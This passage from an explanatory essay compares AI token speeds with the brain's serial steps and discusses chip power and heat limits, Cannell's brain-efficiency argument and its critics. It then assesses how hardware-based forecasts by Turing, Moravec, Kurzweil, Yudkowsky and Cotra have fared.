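| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 98,000 | 490 times |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 343,000 | 1,700 times |

Even the last figure is well short of the 10,000-fold advantage that Yudkowsky and Soares thought possible.

Token counts can also overstate the number of steps. In speculative decoding, which Cerebras uses for Kimi, a small model quickly guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. If the large model accepts three tokens per pass on average, Kimi's 981 tokens a second take 327 passes a second, and its lead falls from 490 times to about 160. Services running on Nvidia hardware also commonly predict several tokens at once, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip*.

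A layer and a neural tick are different units, too. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products. After the multiplication step, adding 8,192 products in pairs takes 13 rounds, so a layer with two such matrix multiplications is at least 28 arithmetic steps deep. A tick may also be equivalent to several layers. If it is equivalent to eight, the upper figure from Beniaguev and colleagues' experiment, the brain would complete the equivalent of 1,600 layers a second, and the 50-fold lead of the model with 100 tokens a second would shrink to about sixfold.

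Another way is to compare tokens with the deliberate steps of human thought. If a model produces 100 tokens a second and a person takes five steps a second, the model is 20 times faster. But some tokens carry a whole inference, while others only finish a word.

None of these ratios measures the quality of the steps. In the discussion below his post, Erdil pointed out that a model with fewer layers writes faster and usually worse. He also said that a pocket calculator would outrank both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if token speed were the only measure. GPT-4 produced tokens more slowly than GPT-3.5, but he thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on hard tasks.

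### Why slow and wide saves energy

Since faster steps are so useful, it may seem odd that chip designers have not simply raised the clock rate. The main reason is heat. Whenever a circuit switches, it charges or discharges a tiny amount of capacitance (its capacity to hold charge), and the energy ends up as heat. The power that a chip uses for switching is roughly

P = a × C × V² × f

where C is the total capacitance, V is the voltage, f is the clock rate and a is the share of the circuits that switch in each cycle. Doubling the clock rate at the same voltage doubles the power. But transistors also need a higher voltage to switch faster, and the voltage counts twice. If voltage has to rise in step with the clock rate, doubling the speed takes eight times the power.

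By the same formula, a core uses 51 per cent of its former power if its designer lowers both the clock rate and the voltage by 20 per cent. Two such cores use about as much power as one did before. Together they get 1.6 times as much done if the work divides evenly, but a single chain of steps takes 25 per cent longer.

Until the mid-2000s, each new generation of chips could run about 40 per cent faster than the last without giving off more heat per square millimetre. Designers made the transistors about 30 per cent shorter and narrower, which halved their area, and lowered the voltage by a similar proportion. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard, who described it in the 1970s. It ended because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off, so designers could not keep lowering the voltage. Without a lower voltage, shrinking the transistors again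 and raising the clock rate by another 40 per cent would have doubled the heat from each square millimetre.

Designers left clock rates at a few gigahertz and used the extra transistors for more cores. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* cites a 2018 lecture by the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson on how this affected serial speed. In the 1980s, a processor's performance on a single sequence of instructions grew by 52 per cent a year, doubling every 20 months. By 2018 it was growing by 3 per cent a year, a rate at which doubling takes 23 years.

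### Is the brain slow because slowness is efficient?

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, argued that evolution made the same tradeoff. Neurons signal at about 70 millivolts, while chips use about a volt. He calculated that transistors at such low voltages could still switch about a thousand times faster than neurons, so low voltage alone doesn't explain why the brain is so slow.

Cannell's explanation starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum heat that erasing a bit of information must release. Switching quickly and reliably takes more energy than that. He estimated that the brain's wiring and synapses already use no more than about ten times the least energy possible for an organ of that size. If so, a brain of the same design would need power in proportion to its speed. By his figures, it would use 10 watts at 1 kilohertz, 10 kilowatts at 1 megahertz and 10 megawatts at 1 gigahertz,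 where it would be hotter than the surface of the sun.

Cannell also considered the energy needed to move data from memory. Unlike a synapse, a graphics chip has to fetch its weights from a few centimetres away. Moving a brain's worth of weights, about 10^15 bits, over three centimetres would take 3 kilojoules. Doing this 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. He concluded that, for a given energy budget, a machine with a slow clock and a huge memory is more powerful than one with a fast clock and a small memory.

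This partly answers the earlier argument that serial methods can save work. Cannell objected that such comparisons ignore the time it takes to reach memory, which increases as the memory grows. A serial machine ten centimetres across that needs data from a random place at every step can take only a few billion steps a second, because signals can't travel faster than light.

Waiting for data reduces the savings but doesn't always cancel them. The earlier shortcut for matching an image fetched only 211 of the million patterns. Even if each fetch began with a wait of 1,000 cycles, the waits would add only 211,000 cycles, and the full comparison would still take about 3,000 times as many cycles as the shortcut.

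Cannell's physics drew the most criticism. He treated a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that release heat as they copy a bit from one to the next. From this he calculated that sending a bit one millimetre takes at least about 10 femtojoules (10^-14 joules). *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* collects the best replies from a contest on his claims. Steven Byrnes argued that the voltage in a short wire on a chip rises almost simultaneously along its whole length, so nothing copies a bit from tile to tile.

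A participant called spxtr offered a coaxial cable as a counterexample. A 100-metre cable that takes in one watt loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry up to 160 billion bits a second. At that rate, it loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of the supposed limit. The cable is far too thick to use inside a chip, and spxtr accepted that real chip wires need 10 to 100 femtojoules, but attributed this to engineering constraints. The contest's organiser, who had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it but still found many of the design trade-offs sensible.

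Fast switching takes more power whether or not the brain is near a physical limit. It is less clear what this implies for machines, because they don't have to get their energy from food. A 10-kilowatt brain would need about 200,000 kilocalories a day, enough food for roughly a hundred people, but a data centre can easily supply that much power. A commenter on Erdil's post estimated that a desktop processor gives off 100,000 times as much heat per cubic centimetre as a brain, and took this to mean there was scope to run a brain's computations much faster.

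Cannell's own figures allow for that. A brain that ran a million times faster would use a million times the power but finish each thought in a millionth of the time, so the energy per thought would stay the same. The difficulty is getting rid of the heat. Engineers can spread the parts out to cool them, but signals then have further to travel. Cannell also claimed only that no machine could think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. That artificial brain could still be far faster than a person.

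### How much faster language models could run

Gwern argued in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025) that language models were nowhere near their speed limits. A model on Cerebras hardware had finished a programming task in 1,500 milliseconds, and he guessed that enough money and effort might cut that to about ten milliseconds, in which time a neuron firing at 200 Hz fires twice. He listed ten ways to reduce delays but said little about their drawbacks. The table groups the main ones and gives the most likely drawback of each.

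| Change | Likely cost |
|---|---|
| Programming languages and vocabularies that pack more into each token | People would struggle to read or change the programs |
| Terser reasoning, or training the model to do it in a few passes | Less depth for problems that need long chains |
| Several attempts at once, or replies prepared before the user has answered | More computation, most of it wasted |
| Fewer layers, fewer weights or lower precision | Less accuracy on hard tasks, unless retraining makes up for it |
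| Higher clock rates with heavier cooling | Power that rises faster than speed |
| Weights wired permanently into the chip | A new chip for every new model |
| Light instead of electricity | Parts too bulky for short connections, by Cannell's estimate |

Only the last three rows are mainly about making each step faster. The others mostly reduce the number of steps the machine takes in a row, which works well unless the problem needs those steps. Gwern also imagined circuits running at 100 GHz in a pool of coolant. According to one of Erdil's commenters, ordinary chips begin to meet physical limits at a twentieth of that rate. Gwern's figure of ten milliseconds is best read as a guess about what several uncertain gains might achieve together.

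Even the fastest hardware of 2026 has some room to run faster. Twenty Cerebras wafers could read all their memory, one after another, in about 42 microseconds, yet the Kimi system takes about a millisecond per token. Other delays must account for nearly all of the difference.

In a comment on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips described a more extreme machine, with a separate multiplier for every weight. For a model with 175 billion weights, that would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Erdil replied that a machine with a multiplier for every synapse in a brain would cover about two square kilometres, and that light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer answered that separate groups of chips could each handle one layer, so signals would rarely need to cross the whole machine.

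At Erdil's rounded figure of 1,000 square millimetres per H100, the smaller machine would cover 310 square metres. If each of 100 layers had its own patch, about 1.8 metres across, light could cross one patch in six nanoseconds and all 100 in 0.6 microseconds. If arithmetic took no time, the machine could generate about 1.7 million tokens a second, which means running 170 million layers in a row each second. That would be 850,000 times the brain's 200 ticks a second. With a single user, only one patch would be working at any moment, so the owner would have a strong reason to share the machine or build a slower one.

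Generating tokens faster also doesn't speed up a whole task by the same factor. Cerebras compared the fast and standard versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on legal, financial and engineering work of matched quality. The fast version generated tokens up to 14 times faster but finished the tasks only 5.6 times faster. If the full 14-fold gain applied, generating tokens took up about 88 per cent of the original time, and the rest went on things such as running software tools. If the time for the rest stayed the same, even generating tokens instantly would make the work less than nine times faster.

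## How beliefs about hardware have shaped AI forecasts

People have compared electronic parts with neurons since the first electronic computers, and many have used the comparison to predict when machines would think. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by about the end of the century, a computer would imitate a person in typed conversation so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling which was which after five minutes.

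In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) argued that machines probably didn't need to get any faster. He estimated that the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, and he called this a "margin of safety". He thought machines did need more memory, about 10^9 binary digits when 10^7 was practicable, but that the main problem was programming. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need fifty years to fill that memory, so he suggested building a simple machine and teaching it like a child.

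By 2000, an ordinary personal computer had roughly the memory Turing asked for and ran far faster than any machine of 1950, but nobody had a program that could pass his test. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that two language models had passed. In their five-minute tests, questioners judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a character, to be the human 73 per cent of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56 per cent of the time. Stored at 16 bits each, the 405 billion parameters in that version of Llama take up about 6,500 times the memory Turing thought enough.

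Turing's margin of safety is weak because it compares one part with one neuron. The Manchester computer he used had about 4,000 valves. If each valve had done the work of a thousand neurons by handling them in turn, the machine could have done the work of four million neurons, while a brain has about a hundred billion. Turing thought that only a small fraction of the brain's memory served higher thinking, so the gap might not have troubled him. He was right that programming was the hard part, and researchers solved much of it by making machines that learn. But the learning took far more computation than his margin allowed for.

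### Perceptrons and what people read into it

Other researchers put their hopes in parallel processing. In the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, many simple units processed an image at the same time, and a final unit combined their outputs by weighted vote. After a demonstration in 1958, The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the machine to lead to one that could walk, talk, see and be conscious of its existence.

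Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two AI researchers at MIT, proved limits on such a vote in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). To tell whether the number of black points in an image is odd, the machine needs at least one unit that takes input from every point. It also can't tell whether a figure is all in one piece if each unit takes input from only a limited number of points and the image is large enough. A serial machine can tell whether the number of black points is odd by going through the points in turn and flipping a single bit at each black one.

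The difficulty comes from allowing only one round of voting. A parallel machine with more depth can combine the points in pairs and get the answer for a million points in 20 rounds. It can also do the job with one extra layer of units between the image and the vote. The first unit in this layer switches on if at least one point is black, the second if at least two are, and so on. The final unit adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. With three black points it gets 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it gets 0. (This doesn't contradict the theorem, because every unit in the extra layer looks at the whole image.)

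Minsky and Papert's theorems in *Perceptrons* are still true, but they don't cover networks with several trained layers, so they never supported a forecast about those networks. Minsky and Papert only judged that the extension to more layers would probably be "sterile". Many readers nonetheless took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general, and American funding for them shrank. The book may have received too much of the blame, since Minsky and Papert wrote in 1988 that progress had nearly stopped before it came out, for lack of theory. Researchers lacked a good way of training the middle layers. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made one widely known in 1986.

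### A thousand processors for logic

In 1982 Japan's trade and industry ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build parallel computers that would reason by logic. A logic program consists of facts and rules, such as "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z". The computer answers questions by applying the rules, and each application counts as one inference. Computers of the time could make perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second. The planners wanted at least 100 million, from about a thousand processors working together, and expected such machines to understand speech, translate languages and give expert advice.

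A machine can do some of this work in parallel, such as trying several rules at once. But it often can't check a rule's second condition until it has an answer to the first, as with Y in the grandparent rule. In 1984 Cynthia Dwork, Paris Kanellakis and John Mitchell proved that unification, the matching operation that logic programs depend on, is P-complete, so extra processors probably can't speed it up much in the worst case. Most matches in real programs are small, so this limit is unlikely to be why the project disappointed.

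By 1992 the project had spent more than $400 million, built prototypes with up to 512 processors and roughly reached the lower end of its speed target. Few people wanted its software, even though the government offered it free. Ordinary serial processors ran the software that customers already had, and they had been improving by about 52 per cent a year, a rate that makes them 66 times faster in a decade. The larger problem was that nobody knew how to write down everyday knowledge as rules, so adding processors produced conclusions faster but did not make them better.

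### Dates from total operations

Hans Moravec's forecasts came from his work on robots with poor vision. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the early 1970s his laboratory's computer was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were powerful enough for human-level intelligence and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought it needed about a million times more computing power. His colleagues found this horribly pessimistic because AI researchers' computers had been stuck at about a million instructions a second for 20 years.

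His estimates changed over the years, and so did the kind of machine he expected to provide the power:

| When he made the forecast | Operations a second needed | Expected machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, with an effort like the Apollo programme | Within about ten years |
| Late 1970s | Not restated | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
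| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec made a bolder forecast in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), writing that the million-fold gap could close in ten years and that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade".

Moravec based his later figures on the retina. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he scaled this up to 10^14 instructions a second. In the 1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, which accounts for the tenfold difference between his last two figures.

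Moravec predicted hardware progress well. In 2004 he noted that Virginia Tech had just linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that passed 10^13 operations a second and cost about six million dollars. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, peaks at about 83 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second, close to his figure for a cheap computer in 2030. But Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) takes Moravec's 1988 book to imply that strong AI would arrive by about 2010, once supercomputers had the power of a brain. Supercomputers had that power by 2010, and strong AI did not follow.

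The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second each, as in the thought experiment that began this subject. His estimate is 200 times Moravec's because he counted every connection working at its limit, while Moravec counted what a program would need to do the same job. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy this much computing by 2023, and he has long predicted human-level AI by 2029. At the RTX 4090's price, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10^13 operations a second in 2023, about 1/400 of what he had predicted. Lower-precision arithmetic, which neural networks can often use, narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

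Kurzweil's forecasts extended a smooth trend in computing to 2059, decades after he expected machines to match people. Yudkowsky recalls asking him, at a talk in about 2004, why computing would keep improving at the old pace after that point. If machines could think thousands of times faster than people, Yudkowsky reasoned, they could do thousands of years of chip research in a few calendar years. Kurzweil replied that faster research was what would keep the trend going. His graph measured operations per dollar, which doesn't show how fast a single train of thought can run.

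### Slower chips, wider networks

The breakthrough that revived neural networks was made on hardware with a lower clock rate than an ordinary desktop processor. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network, later known as AlexNet, in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Its five best guesses left out the right label for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The three had trained it for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Each card had 512 small cores running at about 1.5 GHz, while a good desktop processor ran at over 3 GHz.

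This result fits the hundred-step rule surprisingly well. AlexNet has eight trained layers. If a machine does all the multiplications in a layer at once and then adds the products in pairs, the eight layers take 100 arithmetic steps in a row, not counting a few small operations. Connectionists had inferred in the early 1980s that such a shallow method had to exist, but they could not have known it would take engineers another thirty years to build a good one.

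Training required a much longer sequence of steps. Krizhevsky and his colleagues went through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times, in batches of 128, and adjusted the network after each batch. That makes about 840,000 adjustments, each of which depended on the one before. Graphics cards made each adjustment much faster by doing the work within it in parallel, but the adjustments still had to happen one after another.

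AlexNet also settles part of the argument between Moravec and McCarthy. Its training took about 5 × 10^17 operations. A 1970s computer running a million instructions a second, with one operation per instruction, would have needed 15,000 years. By 2019 researchers had found ways to reach the same accuracy with 44 times less computation, cutting the time to about 340 years. The methods that worked were therefore impractical until hardware improved. McCarthy could still be right that some brilliant idea would have made the old machines sufficient, but nobody has found it.

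### Grading the 2008 conjecture

Yudkowsky suspected in 2008 that a well-designed, midsize cluster could think much faster than a person while using less total computing power than a brain. Today's leading systems run in data centres full of highly parallel chips, but this looks like weaker evidence against his suspicion once one separates the computation needed to run a model from the computation needed to train it.

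Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters and has run at 981 tokens a second. Models of this kind use only a small part of their parameters for each token. The original Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its trillion. If K2.6 uses the same number, with one multiplication and one addition for each, it performs about 6 × 10^13 operations a second at that speed. That is about a sixteenth of the 10^15 that Open Philanthropy judged would more likely than not be enough to match a brain. If it used every parameter for every token, it would perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, which is twice Open Philanthropy's figure and a tenth of Kurzweil's.

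So a machine may already write fluent, often expert text many times faster than a person can while doing fewer operations than a brain. This is only a partial success for the conjecture, because such models still fall short of people at some kinds of work and plausible estimates of the brain's operations differ by a factor of 10,000.

A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 in 30 years. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts the training of GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, at about 10^23 operations, and reports that the computation used to train leading models has since grown 3.6-fold a year. If that growth held for six years, the largest training runs now take about 2 × 10^26 operations, roughly 200 times as many as a brain performs in 30 years. This doesn't count directly against the conjecture, which was about thinking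 rather than learning, but it does count against anyone who concluded from it that a small project with modest hardware could build such a mind.

Yudkowsky also suggested that a designer would reduce the computation needed by replacing the brain's stored answers with longer chains of steps. AI companies mostly did the reverse, building very wide networks that store an enormous amount of information in their parameters and adding long written reasoning only later. His claim about speed has held up, and his claim about total computation might, but his proposed method has produced nothing comparable to these networks outside narrow tasks such as chess.

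The conjecture could still be true, because it was about what a correct design could do, and a design that needs little computation may exist even if all the known ones need a lot. Alexander reports that algorithmic improvements have made training about three times more efficient each year, which gives the conjecture some support, since the methods of any given year clearly used far more computation than necessary. But those improvements have mostly been to highly parallel methods. They are good evidence that intelligence needs fewer operations than today's systems use, but much weaker evidence that long serial chains are the way to reduce the number.

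### Counting the brain's work

Open Philanthropy's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s came from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. His main calculation assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving between one spike every ten seconds and one a second, and allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike's effect. Multiplying these gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He put the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. Some evidence for a requirement that high came from an early version of Beniaguev and colleagues' work, in which imitating a single neuron took about 10^10 FLOP/s, which comes to 10^21 for a hundred billion neurons.

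This calculation doesn't include depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. Carlsmith called the focus on FLOP/s a "key limitation" because a machine also has to store information and move it quickly, and he assumed that it could do both. On that assumption, leaving out depth matters little for his question of how much computation would be enough. Chips can take successive steps faster than neurons can, so a chip that can do all of a brain's operations in time can also keep up with the brain's longest chains of steps.

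The omission matters more when estimating the minimum computation needed. Carlsmith compared his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge, but a better engineer might use far fewer. Similarly, the designer of a mind might use far less computation if she had faster parts than neurons.

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, turned estimates like his into a forecast in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". In outline, she proceeded as follows:

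1. She estimated how large a neural network would have to be to do what a brain does.
2. She estimated how many examples it would take to train a network of that size, and from this the total number of operations.
3. She projected when someone would be able to afford that many, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms.

Cotra repeated this with several other biological starting points, including the computation in all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, which came to more than 10^40 operations. She then took a weighted average. According to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 essay on the report, this gave a 10 per cent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Transformative AI meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

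Her model includes serial time in one form, the time a network might have to work on a task before anyone could tell whether it had done well. She considered cases ranging from seconds to years, but counted longer tasks as requiring more operations, not more waiting. Suppose each example takes an hour at human speed and training requires a million adjustments in a row. Extra chips can run thousands of examples at once, but the adjustments still take a million hours, or 114 years. If the machine works 1,000 times faster than a person, they take six weeks. A forecast that counts only total operations is the same in both cases.

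### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay is an imaginary conversation between himself, Moravec, the staff of Open Philanthropy and others. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. The brain gives them only one data point, which is how much computing power evolution needed when it used methods unlike an engineer's.

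He compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that chips and brains use energy differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how each uses it.

Serial speed is his first example of such a difference. He returned to his argument about slow processors and concluded, this time without hedging, that a skilled enough builder could make a general intelligence with fewer operations per second than a brain if she had a billion serial steps per second to work with instead of 100. He is right that faster serial steps would reduce the operations needed, but nobody knows by how much, and a forecast depends on the amount. A saving of a factor of two would move the date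 by months, while a factor of a million would move it by years.

The comparison with energy is overstated. A shortage of computation clearly held AI back in the 1970s, as the 15,000 years for AlexNet show, but a shortage of electricity did not. A resource that limited past progress can be evidence about future progress even if brains use it differently.

Yudkowsky had also made a forecast of this kind in 1999, as a teenager, when he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level. He mentions it in the essay, along with an old joke that predictions always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of about 2050, which was also about thirty years away.

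### How the forecasts have fared

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her forecast for transformative AI earlier, giving it a 15 per cent chance by 2030, even odds by around 2040 and a 60 per cent chance by 2050. Her reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility of training on short tasks, and surprisingly fast progress.

Alexander reviewed the report in 2026 and found that its most speculative parts had contributed least to its error. The very high and very low anchors roughly cancelled out, and using only the most plausible one would hardly have changed the result. The projections of spending and chip prices were close. The serious error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had relied mainly on the study that found the 44-fold saving for AlexNet, in which the computation needed halved every 16 months, and she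 assumed even slower progress for transformative AI, about 30 per cent a year. The actual rate for leading models was about 200 per cent.

Errors in a projected growth rate compound. Alexander uses figures from a 2025 review by John Crox, which found that effective computation (raw computation multiplied by gains in efficiency) grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's model and a later version by Tom Davidson had projected 3.6-fold. Over five years, the projected rate gives a 600-fold increase and the actual rate a 140,000-fold one. If the gap to human-level AI was roughly twelve powers of ten in 2020, as Alexander estimates, steady growth would close it in 22 years at the projected rate and 12 at the actual rate. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030.

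Alexander counts this as a success for the method, since correcting one or two numbers would have made the forecast look prescient. That is somewhat generous, because Cotra's published version gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect, and people made the correction only after seeing what had happened. Nobody yet knows whether 2030 is right either. But the record also counts against Yudkowsky's claim that the approach never works. He had expected new ideas to make such calculations irrelevant, but through 2026 AI has mostly improved along measurable trends in computation and efficiency. Alexander notes that Yudkowsky was still right that 2050 was probably too late, since he had argued that researchers would find a faster route if the known one was slow.

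Alexander identifies one change in the trends since 2020. The length of the tasks that AI systems could complete began to rise faster from about 2024, when companies trained models to reason at length before answering. Longer reasoning adds depth to the computation, which Cotra's model did not measure. He thinks the effect was too small, compared with twelve orders of magnitude, to explain much of her error.

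Forecasters have also begun to make estimates that don't rely on comparisons with the brain. The AI Futures Project, which publishes regular forecasts, estimates how much effective computation an automated programmer will need from the length of the coding tasks that existing systems can do. This method uses measurements of machines instead of a guess about biology, but forecasters still have to guess what length of task a system must handle before it can replace programmers.

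### Limits, trends and dates

Hardware arguments have worked best as limits on particular methods. Moravec was right that 1970s computers were too weak for useful robot vision. He was also right, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), that AI tends to improve at the pace that researchers get faster machines. The hundred-step rule was a similarly good guide. Neither argument required a complete theory of intelligence or gave a date.

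Arguments based on a machine's design have done worse. Turing thought that machines needed more memory and the right programs but probably not more speed, readers of *Perceptrons* thought parallel networks were a dead end, and the planners in Japan thought parallel logic was the way forward. Each combined a true claim about hardware with an untested assumption about which methods would work on it, and the assumption was wrong.

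Forecasts that date human-level AI by when computers will match the brain's operations per second are harder to judge, because several of the dates are still in the future. Bostrom made a case in 1998 for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, he, Moravec and Kurzweil will all look farsighted, but little of that success would be due to their arithmetic. Moravec expected a cheap computer to reach 10^14 operations a second by about 2030, and Kurzweil expected one to reach 200 times as many by 2023. They could both be right about the date of human-level AI only if at least one of them was badly wrong about how much computing power it needs.
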